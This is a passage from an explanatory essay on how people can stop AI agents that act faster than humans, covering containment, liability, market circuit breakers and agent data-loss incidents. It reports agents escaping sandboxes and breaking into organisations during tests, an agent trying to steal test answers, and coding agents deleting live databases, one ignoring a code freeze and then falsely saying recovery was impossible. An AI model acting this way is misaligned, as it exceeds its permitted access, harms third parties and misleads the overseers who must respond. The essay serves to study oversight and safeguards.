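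Even meeting all three conditions may not be enough. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about it for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA had years to act before that weekend, so the collapse does not show that it needed to react faster.

A warning may also look too minor to justify a halt. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem in armed forces, where human control may shrink in steps too small to notice until people have ceded their authority. It suggests tracking such changes over long periods, although researchers would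 first need to define clearly what to measure.

Critics reply that people usually respond to problems they can see. Davidson argues that people can understand a gradual danger as it develops and use powerful AI to help solve it, whereas they may notice a takeover too late. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might correct the problem. Jedlička expects political movements, conflict and differences between countries to slow or redirect the spread of AI.

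This objection is strong against any claim that decline is inevitable, but weaker against the claim that people may fail to act in time, because resistance can come late or aim at the wrong target. Christiano's first story already includes popular pushes for reform, most of them badly directed. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring either, since he thinks the social conflict AI provokes could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

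### Making people willing and able to stop a system

If people have time to stop a system but fail to use it, the remedy is to give someone the authority to stop the system and a reason to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations name a person responsible for each consequential decision and record any challenge to it before acting. They also want an independent supervisor inside each leading laboratory, paid from a common fund, who could halt large training runs, releases or the use of agents outside a sandbox. Each laboratory would publish how long a new system took to build and how long an independent team took to review it, to show whether checking is keeping up with development.

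They consider the power to stop an agent "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. They also want to protect people who use that power, as Toyota does by letting any worker pull a cord to stop production without being punished. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless someone renewed it. Agents that everyone has forgotten about may keep running at present, but an expiry date would shut them down.

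Other measures reduce the cost of stopping. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who can still do the work, and practised procedures for switching over. In the example above, these might keep the cost nearer to $50,000 than to $2 million, so that the company could afford to act on an uncertain warning.

Nobody has yet shown that the proposed rules would work for AI. *Who Can Say No* discloses that three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper acknowledges that too much personal liability could lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, and that a record of who is responsible does not help if a system acts faster than a person can respond. It proposes treating the decision to let such a system run as irreversible and requiring two people to approve it beforehand.

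### How a slow loss can make a fast failure unstoppable

People who fear sudden action can accept most of this argument and say it strengthens their own case. Suppose that a bank's payment agent makes an error that becomes irreversible after two hours. Staff need 10 minutes to notice, 20 to decide and 5 to stop the agent, so they prevent the harm with 85 minutes to spare. Some years later, fewer people are watching and nobody is sure who may halt payments. The agent is no faster than before, but staff now need an hour to notice, 90 minutes to decide and the same 5 minutes to stop it. Their response takes 155 minutes and comes too late.

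In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a similar process for society as a whole. They expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access and permissions in important settings, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". The systems could then cause a loss of control as soon as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggered it, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. The argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

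Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this "accumulative" kind of catastrophe to smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption. It might seem gradual or sudden, depending on whether the account starts with the first harm or the final shock.

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario does not require a sudden shock at the end, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers it a major problem even for a world that has survived the other threats from AI. But Davidson would put off most work on it, because people will understand it better once it begins. Waiting is reasonable only if people can still respond by then, which requires staff who know how to do the work themselves and leaders whose orders to halt still have an effect.

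## The view that ordinary engineering can keep agents in check

A third group of writers accepts that a person cannot react as fast as a program, but thinks people can limit in advance what the program is able to touch, much as a bank limits what a new cashier can pay out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an influential version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

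### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that discussions of superintelligence conflate capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. A chess program can beat every human player and still have no power because it is connected only to a chessboard. They say people would lose control in two steps. Capable systems would first acquire power, and then those powerful systems would act against human interests. Writers who fear superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and try to prevent the second by aligning the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on preventing the first step. They expect capability to keep rising indefinitely, so they want people to be careful about how much power they give AI systems.

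Proponents of this view grant that people are slow, but say this doesn't matter in most areas of work, which do not require fast reactions. Where a task does require them, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole. This is a good answer to the worry that people will have to give up control to get work done, but a weaker answer to the worry about unwanted actions. An agent tidying a customer database will make any mistakes at full speed, even though the task isn't urgent.

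Supporters of this view rely on limits that people set before an agent acts. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they think the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They would borrow methods from older fields. Security specialists use "least privilege", which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Safety engineers build fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which halt a system when it crosses a set threshold. Software designers can make changes reversible.

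### Slow adoption where errors are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to hand control to AI slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around it. AI adoption may be no quicker where errors are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades of testing and improvement because their developers could not let them crash thousands of times.

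A system would therefore have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They say its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

They expect market forces to do much to make agents safe, and cite self-driving taxis as an example. Waymo, which was cautious, became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They think safety was part of the reason. But the example covers only a handful of companies, and regulators had the power to take them off the road, so it is better evidence that safety pays under supervision than in an open market.

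### Supervising agents like employees

The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar conclusion in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI in 2025. He was replying to a 2024 warning by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that organisations might have to cut back on human checks of AI decisions or lose to competitors that did.

Lee had run into the problem himself while testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It kept asking him to approve commands that he often did not understand, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. He felt fairly safe because the agent could reach only the files in its working folder. Other coding agents run in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer that a user can delete when the task is over.

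He thinks least privilege should work better on agents than on people. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs the access that all of them require, but a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires.

Work must eventually leave the sandbox, and for this Lee relies on the process organisations already use for important decisions, in which someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. Software companies test new code, have an experienced developer read it, and may release it to 1% of users first. An agent might one day design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months, so a week of review would add little delay. Lee is not very worried about agents having hidden motives, because organisations have long experience of employees who deceive them.

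The factory is a favourable example because carrying out the plan is slow, so review adds little delay. Deleting a file or sending a payment takes no time once someone has approved it, so review slows it down considerably. In the readers' discussion at Understanding AI, one reader asked whether anyone would want a slow bodyguard. A reply, apparently Lee's, conceded that combat was one of the harder cases and that armies would probably hand some decisions to machines with bad results, but expected generals to keep the strategic ones. Another reply, apparently also Lee's, pointed to lawyers who got into trouble for filing AI-written briefs they had not checked. The profession learned to check them, but people can learn this way only if the early mistakes are small enough to survive.

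### Why speed need not decide the outcome

Together these writers offer an argument with four premises:

1. An agent can damage only what it can reach.
2. People choose what it can reach.
3. Firms that grant too much access pay for the damage, so they have a reason to be careful.
4. People can make dangerous actions slow, limited or reversible before the agent starts.

If all four hold, people may be able to stop a model in time even if it acts faster than they do. Wiener's driver crashes because the car reaches the wall before the brakes can stop it. Engineers can give people more time by delaying the point at which a model's actions could do serious damage.

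Suppose a company's agent can send payments instantly, and staff need 45 minutes to notice and stop a bad one. The company could hold every payment above $1,000 for 24 hours and cap the total of smaller ones at $20,000 a day. Staff would have more than 23 hours to spare on any large payment, and the company could lose at most $20,000 a day on small ones. Both figures would stay the same even if the agent were a thousand times faster, whether the bad payment came from error, misalignment or misuse.

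### The 2026 incidents as failures of containment

Many security practitioners thought the agent break-ins of 2026 supported this view. After OpenAI's test agents got into Hugging Face's systems, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the episode "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He pointed out in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* that the agents used the same kinds of technique as human intruders, and that Hugging Face's existing detection systems caught them. He concluded that decades-old defences, such as strict control of credentials and fewer connections to the internet, still decide the outcome. He drew the same lesson when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models got in through common weaknesses such as poor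 passwords.

Others blamed much the same thing. The software writer Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, likened the break-in to a virus escaping from a laboratory and said model builders lacked sufficient controls. Recorded Future titled its analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. According to Forrester, a research firm, OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and relied on the sandbox to compensate. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted by Ramesh (2026) in *When the sandbox won't hold*, faulted OpenAI for assessing the risk only once, at the start, even though an agent can gain new abilities during a long task.

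By OpenAI's account, as summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody was running them during the tests. If that is right, OpenAI had more than a day to intervene and missed the chance for a reason that had little to do with speed. But an alert does not guarantee a response, as was already clear in May, when OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic.

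Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they write that control of AI agents is "not a solved problem" and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They do not accept that companies only need to apply 30-year-old security methods to a new product. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

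Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and evaluating a model. That admission weakens their original argument more than it may seem to. In 2025 they expected testing to filter out a robot that stole paperclips before it could do any harm. But in 2026 the harm began during a test, when OpenAI's agents tried to steal the answers.

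### Who pays for the damage

The argument assumes that firms bear the consequences of their mistakes, but often other people do. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this problem themselves in 2025, noting that steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all once competed by neglecting safety because they could leave the costs to others. They noted that such races end when regulation makes companies bear those costs. They thought social media had gone badly partly because it is so hard to trace harms to a product.

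A company can profit from giving an agent risky access if others would bear most of the loss. In a hypothetical case, wider access would save a company $200,000 a year but carry a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million loss, which is an expected loss of $500,000 a year. A company that would bear the whole loss should refuse. If customers and strangers would bear 80% of it, the company's own expected loss is only $100,000, so it profits on average by granting the access. The law would have to make the company bear more than 40% of the loss for refusing to be the more profitable choice.

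Agents can easily harm people who have no dealings with the company that runs them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that an agent's errors may hurt business partners as well as outsiders who had no say in the decision to use it. Holistic AI (2026) reports a small example from Australia, where a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled a stranger's booking and could not restore it. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* recounts one of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude published a malicious software package. The package was downloadable for about an hour and reached 15 systems, including one belonging to a security company that was not the target of the test.

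It is also unclear whether OpenAI will face much of a penalty for the July break-in. Hugging Face did not sue but formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which an article in Tech Policy Press considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. The same article argues that no criminal offence clearly covers what happened. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He also asked how the case differed from the Morris Worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet. One of his readers answered that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

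Civil liability may fill some of the gap. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Anat Lior, a law professor quoted there, said courts can find fault without understanding a model's inner workings, just as they could infer it from a driverless car running a red light.

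Liability also depends on someone finding out about the incident. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May involving the software service RubyGems. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that unclear reporting duties in the EU may be part of the reason. Harsher rules could make this worse, since Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) includes a warning that badly designed regulation could discourage companies from coming forward.

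Kapoor and Narayanan now say that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should clarify this. Their third premise is therefore partly a proposal, since it relies on laws that the United States had not clearly adopted when the break-ins happened.

### Access that widens before reliability is shown

Companies are also granting access faster than the argument predicts. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineers write that Claude now routinely gets enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have rejected outright a year earlier. They say better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing. They also say that what is lost by not deploying agents is now a strong reason to adopt them, provided the products can be made safe.

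Growth in the possible damage can offset or outweigh a drop in the number of failures. If failures become 10 times rarer while the possible damage from each one becomes 20 times larger, the expected damage doubles, even though the company sees fewer failures and has reason to feel safer.

Gus Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, contrasts this with Waymo, which spent over a decade developing its self-driving cars before it opened its fully driverless service to the public, and started on new, sunny suburban roads. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg thinks AI agents, by contrast, have reached the public with reliability far behind their abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about reliability. A paper they coauthored, described by the Berkman Klein Center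 (2026), proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because it lags behind.

Lee would reply that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers already give up much speed for caution, because a serious error harms them more than a delay. It is reasonable to expect this of industries with strict regulators and a history of disasters. The argument is less reassuring about software companies, which can give an agent access to their own systems in an afternoon, and the break-ins of 2026 began at AI companies.

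### Barriers with unknown flaws

The first two premises depend on what "reach" means. If it means the access that people have granted, then people do choose it, but an agent that gets around a barrier can damage things outside that access. If it means everything the agent can actually get to, then the agent can damage nothing else, but people no longer fully choose it. The two meanings coincide for an agent that cannot break through barriers, and the argument is then sound. OpenAI's agents, however, got out of their sandbox through a flaw that nobody had known about.

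One of Lee's readers made this objection in 2025, saying that a sandbox works only on an AI that is not capable enough to hack its way out. Another replied that plenty of software developers could break out of the sandboxes they work in, and that employers manage them perfectly well. But developers would risk their careers by breaking out, and they seldom spend hours trying every possible way to do it. If a barrier stops 999 in 1,000 attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but a group of agents making 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

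A second barrier of the same quality would reduce that chance to about 0.1%, which is why engineers use several layers. But the calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, and a model good at finding flaws in one piece of software may be good at finding them in the next. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier endorsed a finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, the kind of barrier Lee relied on heavily, cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

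Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, went further in Fortune (2026), writing that people had long expected an event like the July break-in and that the world's best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent it. Her view seems to contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but both could be right. Better monitoring might have stopped those agents, but nobody yet has a method that will reliably stop more capable ones. Ritika Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the systems can do.

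Some security practitioners rely on more than barriers. McKerchar advises companies to assume that an agent can reach the whole internet until they prove otherwise, and he also values the model's own restraint as a second layer of defence. In Anthropic's incidents, the newest of the three Claude models stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, while the oldest carried on. Kapoor and Narayanan still think companies would do more good by spending additional money on control than on alignment.

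They remain cautiously optimistic because the public learned of the agents' behaviour, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. Both limitations could change. McKerchar observes that agents have little material to learn stealth from, and that the kind of training used for coding doesn't reward a model for avoiding detection. But a developer could accidentally start to reward it, for example by penalising only the misbehaviour its monitors detected, and might then get fewer alarms and mistake the drop for progress.

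## What fast automated trading has shown

Financial markets have the longest record of machines acting faster than their human supervisors. Trading programs have direct access to large sums of money, and exchanges record the time of every order, so investigators can reconstruct failures in detail. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the US stock market plunged and recovered within about half an hour. In 2012, faulty software at a single firm, Knight Capital, ran for 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million.

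### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote its timeline, given here in Eastern time:

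- 2:32 p.m.: In an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.
- 2:45:28: The program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. CME's system automatically paused trading.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumed. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover.
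- 3:08: The E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

Most of the fall came in the four and a half minutes before the pause, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another index of large companies, lost about 1,000 points. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that hundreds of billions of dollars in market value disappeared and came back without any news that could explain it. The end of the fall was far too fast for a person to follow. CME reported in a letter on the SEC website that the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second, including the last six points in five milliseconds.

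The fund's program tried to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell about 1,800 in the next. If alarm pushed volume up to 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400. On 6 May, volume rose while buyers were disappearing, so the rule called for faster selling just as the market became less able to absorb it.

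CME's pause guards against chains of stop orders. A stop order sells automatically once the price falls to a set level, and that sale can lower the price enough to trigger another. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, the system suspends trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new price. Because the pause is automatic, nobody at the exchange had to notice the crash or decide how to respond.

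Individual shares had no such pause, and some traded at extreme prices. The consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and was back at $39.51 by 2:50, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. According to CME Group, trading venues cancelled the one-cent Accenture trades, and Nasdaq announced that it would cancel every trade more than 60% off the market price. Nasdaq's rule would not have cancelled the trade of an investor who had sold at half the normal price.

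### An unsettled dispute about the cause

The official account blames the fund's large order and the unsettled market. CME Group (2010) objected that the fund made less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half its contracts as prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and customer, but its second point fits the official figures, since the fund had sold only 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the pause.

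High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices did not change during the crash. But they and similar short-term traders together never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) suggest another cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line across markets.

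Five years after the crash, US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it by "spoofing", which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted in a settlement that he contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders that day. His program's orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini, but he cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because his orders were far from the current price and they found that such orders had almost no effect on later prices.

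Researchers also disagree about how much the pause helped. CME Group testified that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while shares, which were not paused, kept falling. Aldrich and colleagues point to another possible cause of the recovery. Reports of trades had been reaching the market later and later, and prices recovered soon after the system began to label these reports as delayed. They leave open whether the pause was necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

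Researchers with records accurate to the millisecond were still arguing about the cause years later. Nobody could have worked it out during the crash. The size of the price movement triggered the pause, so nobody had to know the cause first.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had updated its order-routing software to take part. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

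A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers that ran the software, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

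When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server began to fill customers' orders over and over. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

Knight had received a warning. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails naming the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

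When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. The main monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While the system kept trading, engineers looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

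### The loss formula applied to Knight

Knight lost $460 million on the unwanted positions it built up in 45 minutes, an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the trading after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. These figures are rough, because $460 million was the eventual loss on the positions, and the engineers' attempted repair made the errors come faster.

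The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. If losses had been in proportion to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000.

Knight's senior staff saw the problem almost at once, so most of the 45 minutes went on deciding what to do. Much like Wiener's operator, the staff had a working off switch but did not know when to use it. They could have disconnected the router without finding the fault, but they spent the time looking for it.

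The speed of the trading also explains less of the failure than the 45 minutes suggest. The first detectable sign came 89 minutes before the market opened, so Knight had time to prevent the entire loss. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could also have prevented it. Writers who trust ordinary engineering can therefore cite Knight as an example, but so can those who worry about speed, because each minute of confusion was extremely expensive once trading began.

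### Price bands, halts and limits on orders

Regulators responded to the flash crash with three kinds of automatic safeguard.

The first applies to individual shares. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling shares under its own rules, but orders went to other venues and the shares' prices kept falling. In June 2010 regulators therefore introduced a pause that every exchange had to observe, as *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* explains. The pause applied to any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

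Price bands later took over this job. The SEC's investor guide, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, explains that they prevent trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band and an average of $40, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Such a band would have blocked the one-cent trades in Accenture.

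The second safeguard halts trading across the whole market. Such halts existed in 2010, but they required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the flash crash did not trigger one. Since April 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close has stopped trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The new trading halts give people time to think, but they cannot restore prices that have fallen for a good reason. Exchanges used them four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight* reports that on the first three days prices recovered slightly after the halt but then fell further. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares and helped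 to stabilise the market overall.

The third safeguard acts before an order reaches the market. In November 2010 the SEC banned brokers from giving customers unfiltered access to exchanges. Its chair, Mary Schapiro, compared such access to lending car keys to a friend without a licence. Brokers must have automatic checks that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. With limited exceptions, they must control these checks themselves, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

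This rule on automatic limits was already in force when Knight's software failed, but it had not ensured that Knight's limits were connected to anything. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

### From markets to agents

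Trading in the E-mini is unusually easy to halt automatically because it happens on one exchange, which can stop all of it at once. Shares were harder to protect in 2010 because they trade in many places, and AI agents are even harder to stop automatically.

| | E-mini | US shares in 2010 | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where actions take effect | One exchange | Many trading venues | Databases, e-mail, cloud services and other systems with different owners |
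| Who can halt them | The exchange | Each venue separately, except in a very large market fall | Each owner, within its own systems |
| Sign of trouble | A sudden price movement | A sudden price movement | Often nothing that separates a harmful action from a wanted one |
| Undoing the damage | The exchange can cancel trades | Venues can cancel trades | Depends on backups and on whether outsiders have seen the data |

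The most important difference between automated trading and AI agents may be how trouble can be detected. A computer can detect a 5% fall in price without knowing its cause. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, a separate INSEAD Knowledge account of his research with Menkveld, Yueshen compares strains between markets to the mild tremors that precede an earthquake. But a database records an agent's deletion of 1,000 customer records the same way whether or not the owner wanted it. Companies can count some of an agent's actions, such as payments or deletions per minute, and build automatic stops around those counts, but the counts would not reveal a single e-mail that discloses a secret.

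Cancelling a trade is also easier than undoing much of what agents do. An exchange knows both parties to a trade and has the authority to reverse it. It can also cancel many trades at once under a published rule, but Knight still lost $460 million.

The programs in these cases had no goals of their own and did not reason about what they were doing. Power Peg, for example, only repeated an instruction. Speed and access were enough to cause serious harm, so an agent does not need to be misaligned to do the same. A program can also get around a safeguard without intending to. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading, orders moved to other venues because the market allowed them to.

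These cases provide much less evidence about an agent that does look for a way around a stop. When CME paused the E-mini, no trading program could restart it, and none had any reason to try. The cases are also famous failures selected from years when automated trading mostly worked, so they cannot show how often fast systems go wrong. Regulators could improve the safeguards after 2010 because the market had survived the crash, and most prices had returned to normal the same afternoon.

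## Data lost to coding agents in seconds or minutes

Unlike Knight Capital's software, which repeated a fixed instruction, a coding agent chooses its own commands. Since 2025, several companies and developers have reported that an agent deleted their data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. The fullest accounts come from the people who lost the data and the companies that hosted it. They have reputations to protect, but they know their own systems. Press reports, by contrast, contradict one another even on whether anyone got the data back.

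### Replit and SaaStr

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building a web app with Replit's coding agent. He was "vibe coding", or describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. SaaStr later reported that the agent had deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

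The agent could reach the live data because Replit then used a single database for development and the finished app. SaaStr admits it never considered that the two might share one. Lemkin had also ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's design made it impossible to enforce one.

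Lemkin followed the agent's work closely and posted about it as he went, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, but he was apparently not watching when the deletion happened. According to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he ordered the freeze and found the data gone when he returned to the project. Nobody seems to have measured how long the deletion took. The phrase "in seconds", which Analytics India Magazine repeats, is the agent's own description.

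The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The data was recovered, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery, while Gil writes in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin retrieved the data himself.

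SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery. An agent can therefore delay recovery by misleading the person who has to decide how to respond. If Lemkin had believed the agent until the saved versions expired, a reversible loss would have become permanent, however quickly he had noticed it. Replit now has its agent work on a development database separate from the live one.

### PocketOS

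The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the date as 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

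The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete live data. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

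Crane does not say whether anyone was watching the agent. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had finished long before. Someone reading every step might have noticed the agent looking for a token unrelated to its task, so they may have had a little more than nine seconds to stop it.

Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups inside the volume and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them all. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane believed his newest usable copy was three months old. His customers had people arriving to collect cars but no record of who those people were. He spent the Saturday helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

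Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, Abdelwahab reports in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days after the loss. Crane wrote his account before then, so it does not conflict with Railway's on this point. The two accounts do conflict about the token. Crane says that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious.

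Because the offsite copies existed, people had days to prevent a permanent loss of data, although Saturday's disruption to the rental firms could not be undone. PocketOS could not have counted on those copies in advance. Earlier the same month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer that when a program sent a deletion request directly to Railway, the deletion was immediate and permanent. Only people who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since extended that delay to direct requests, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

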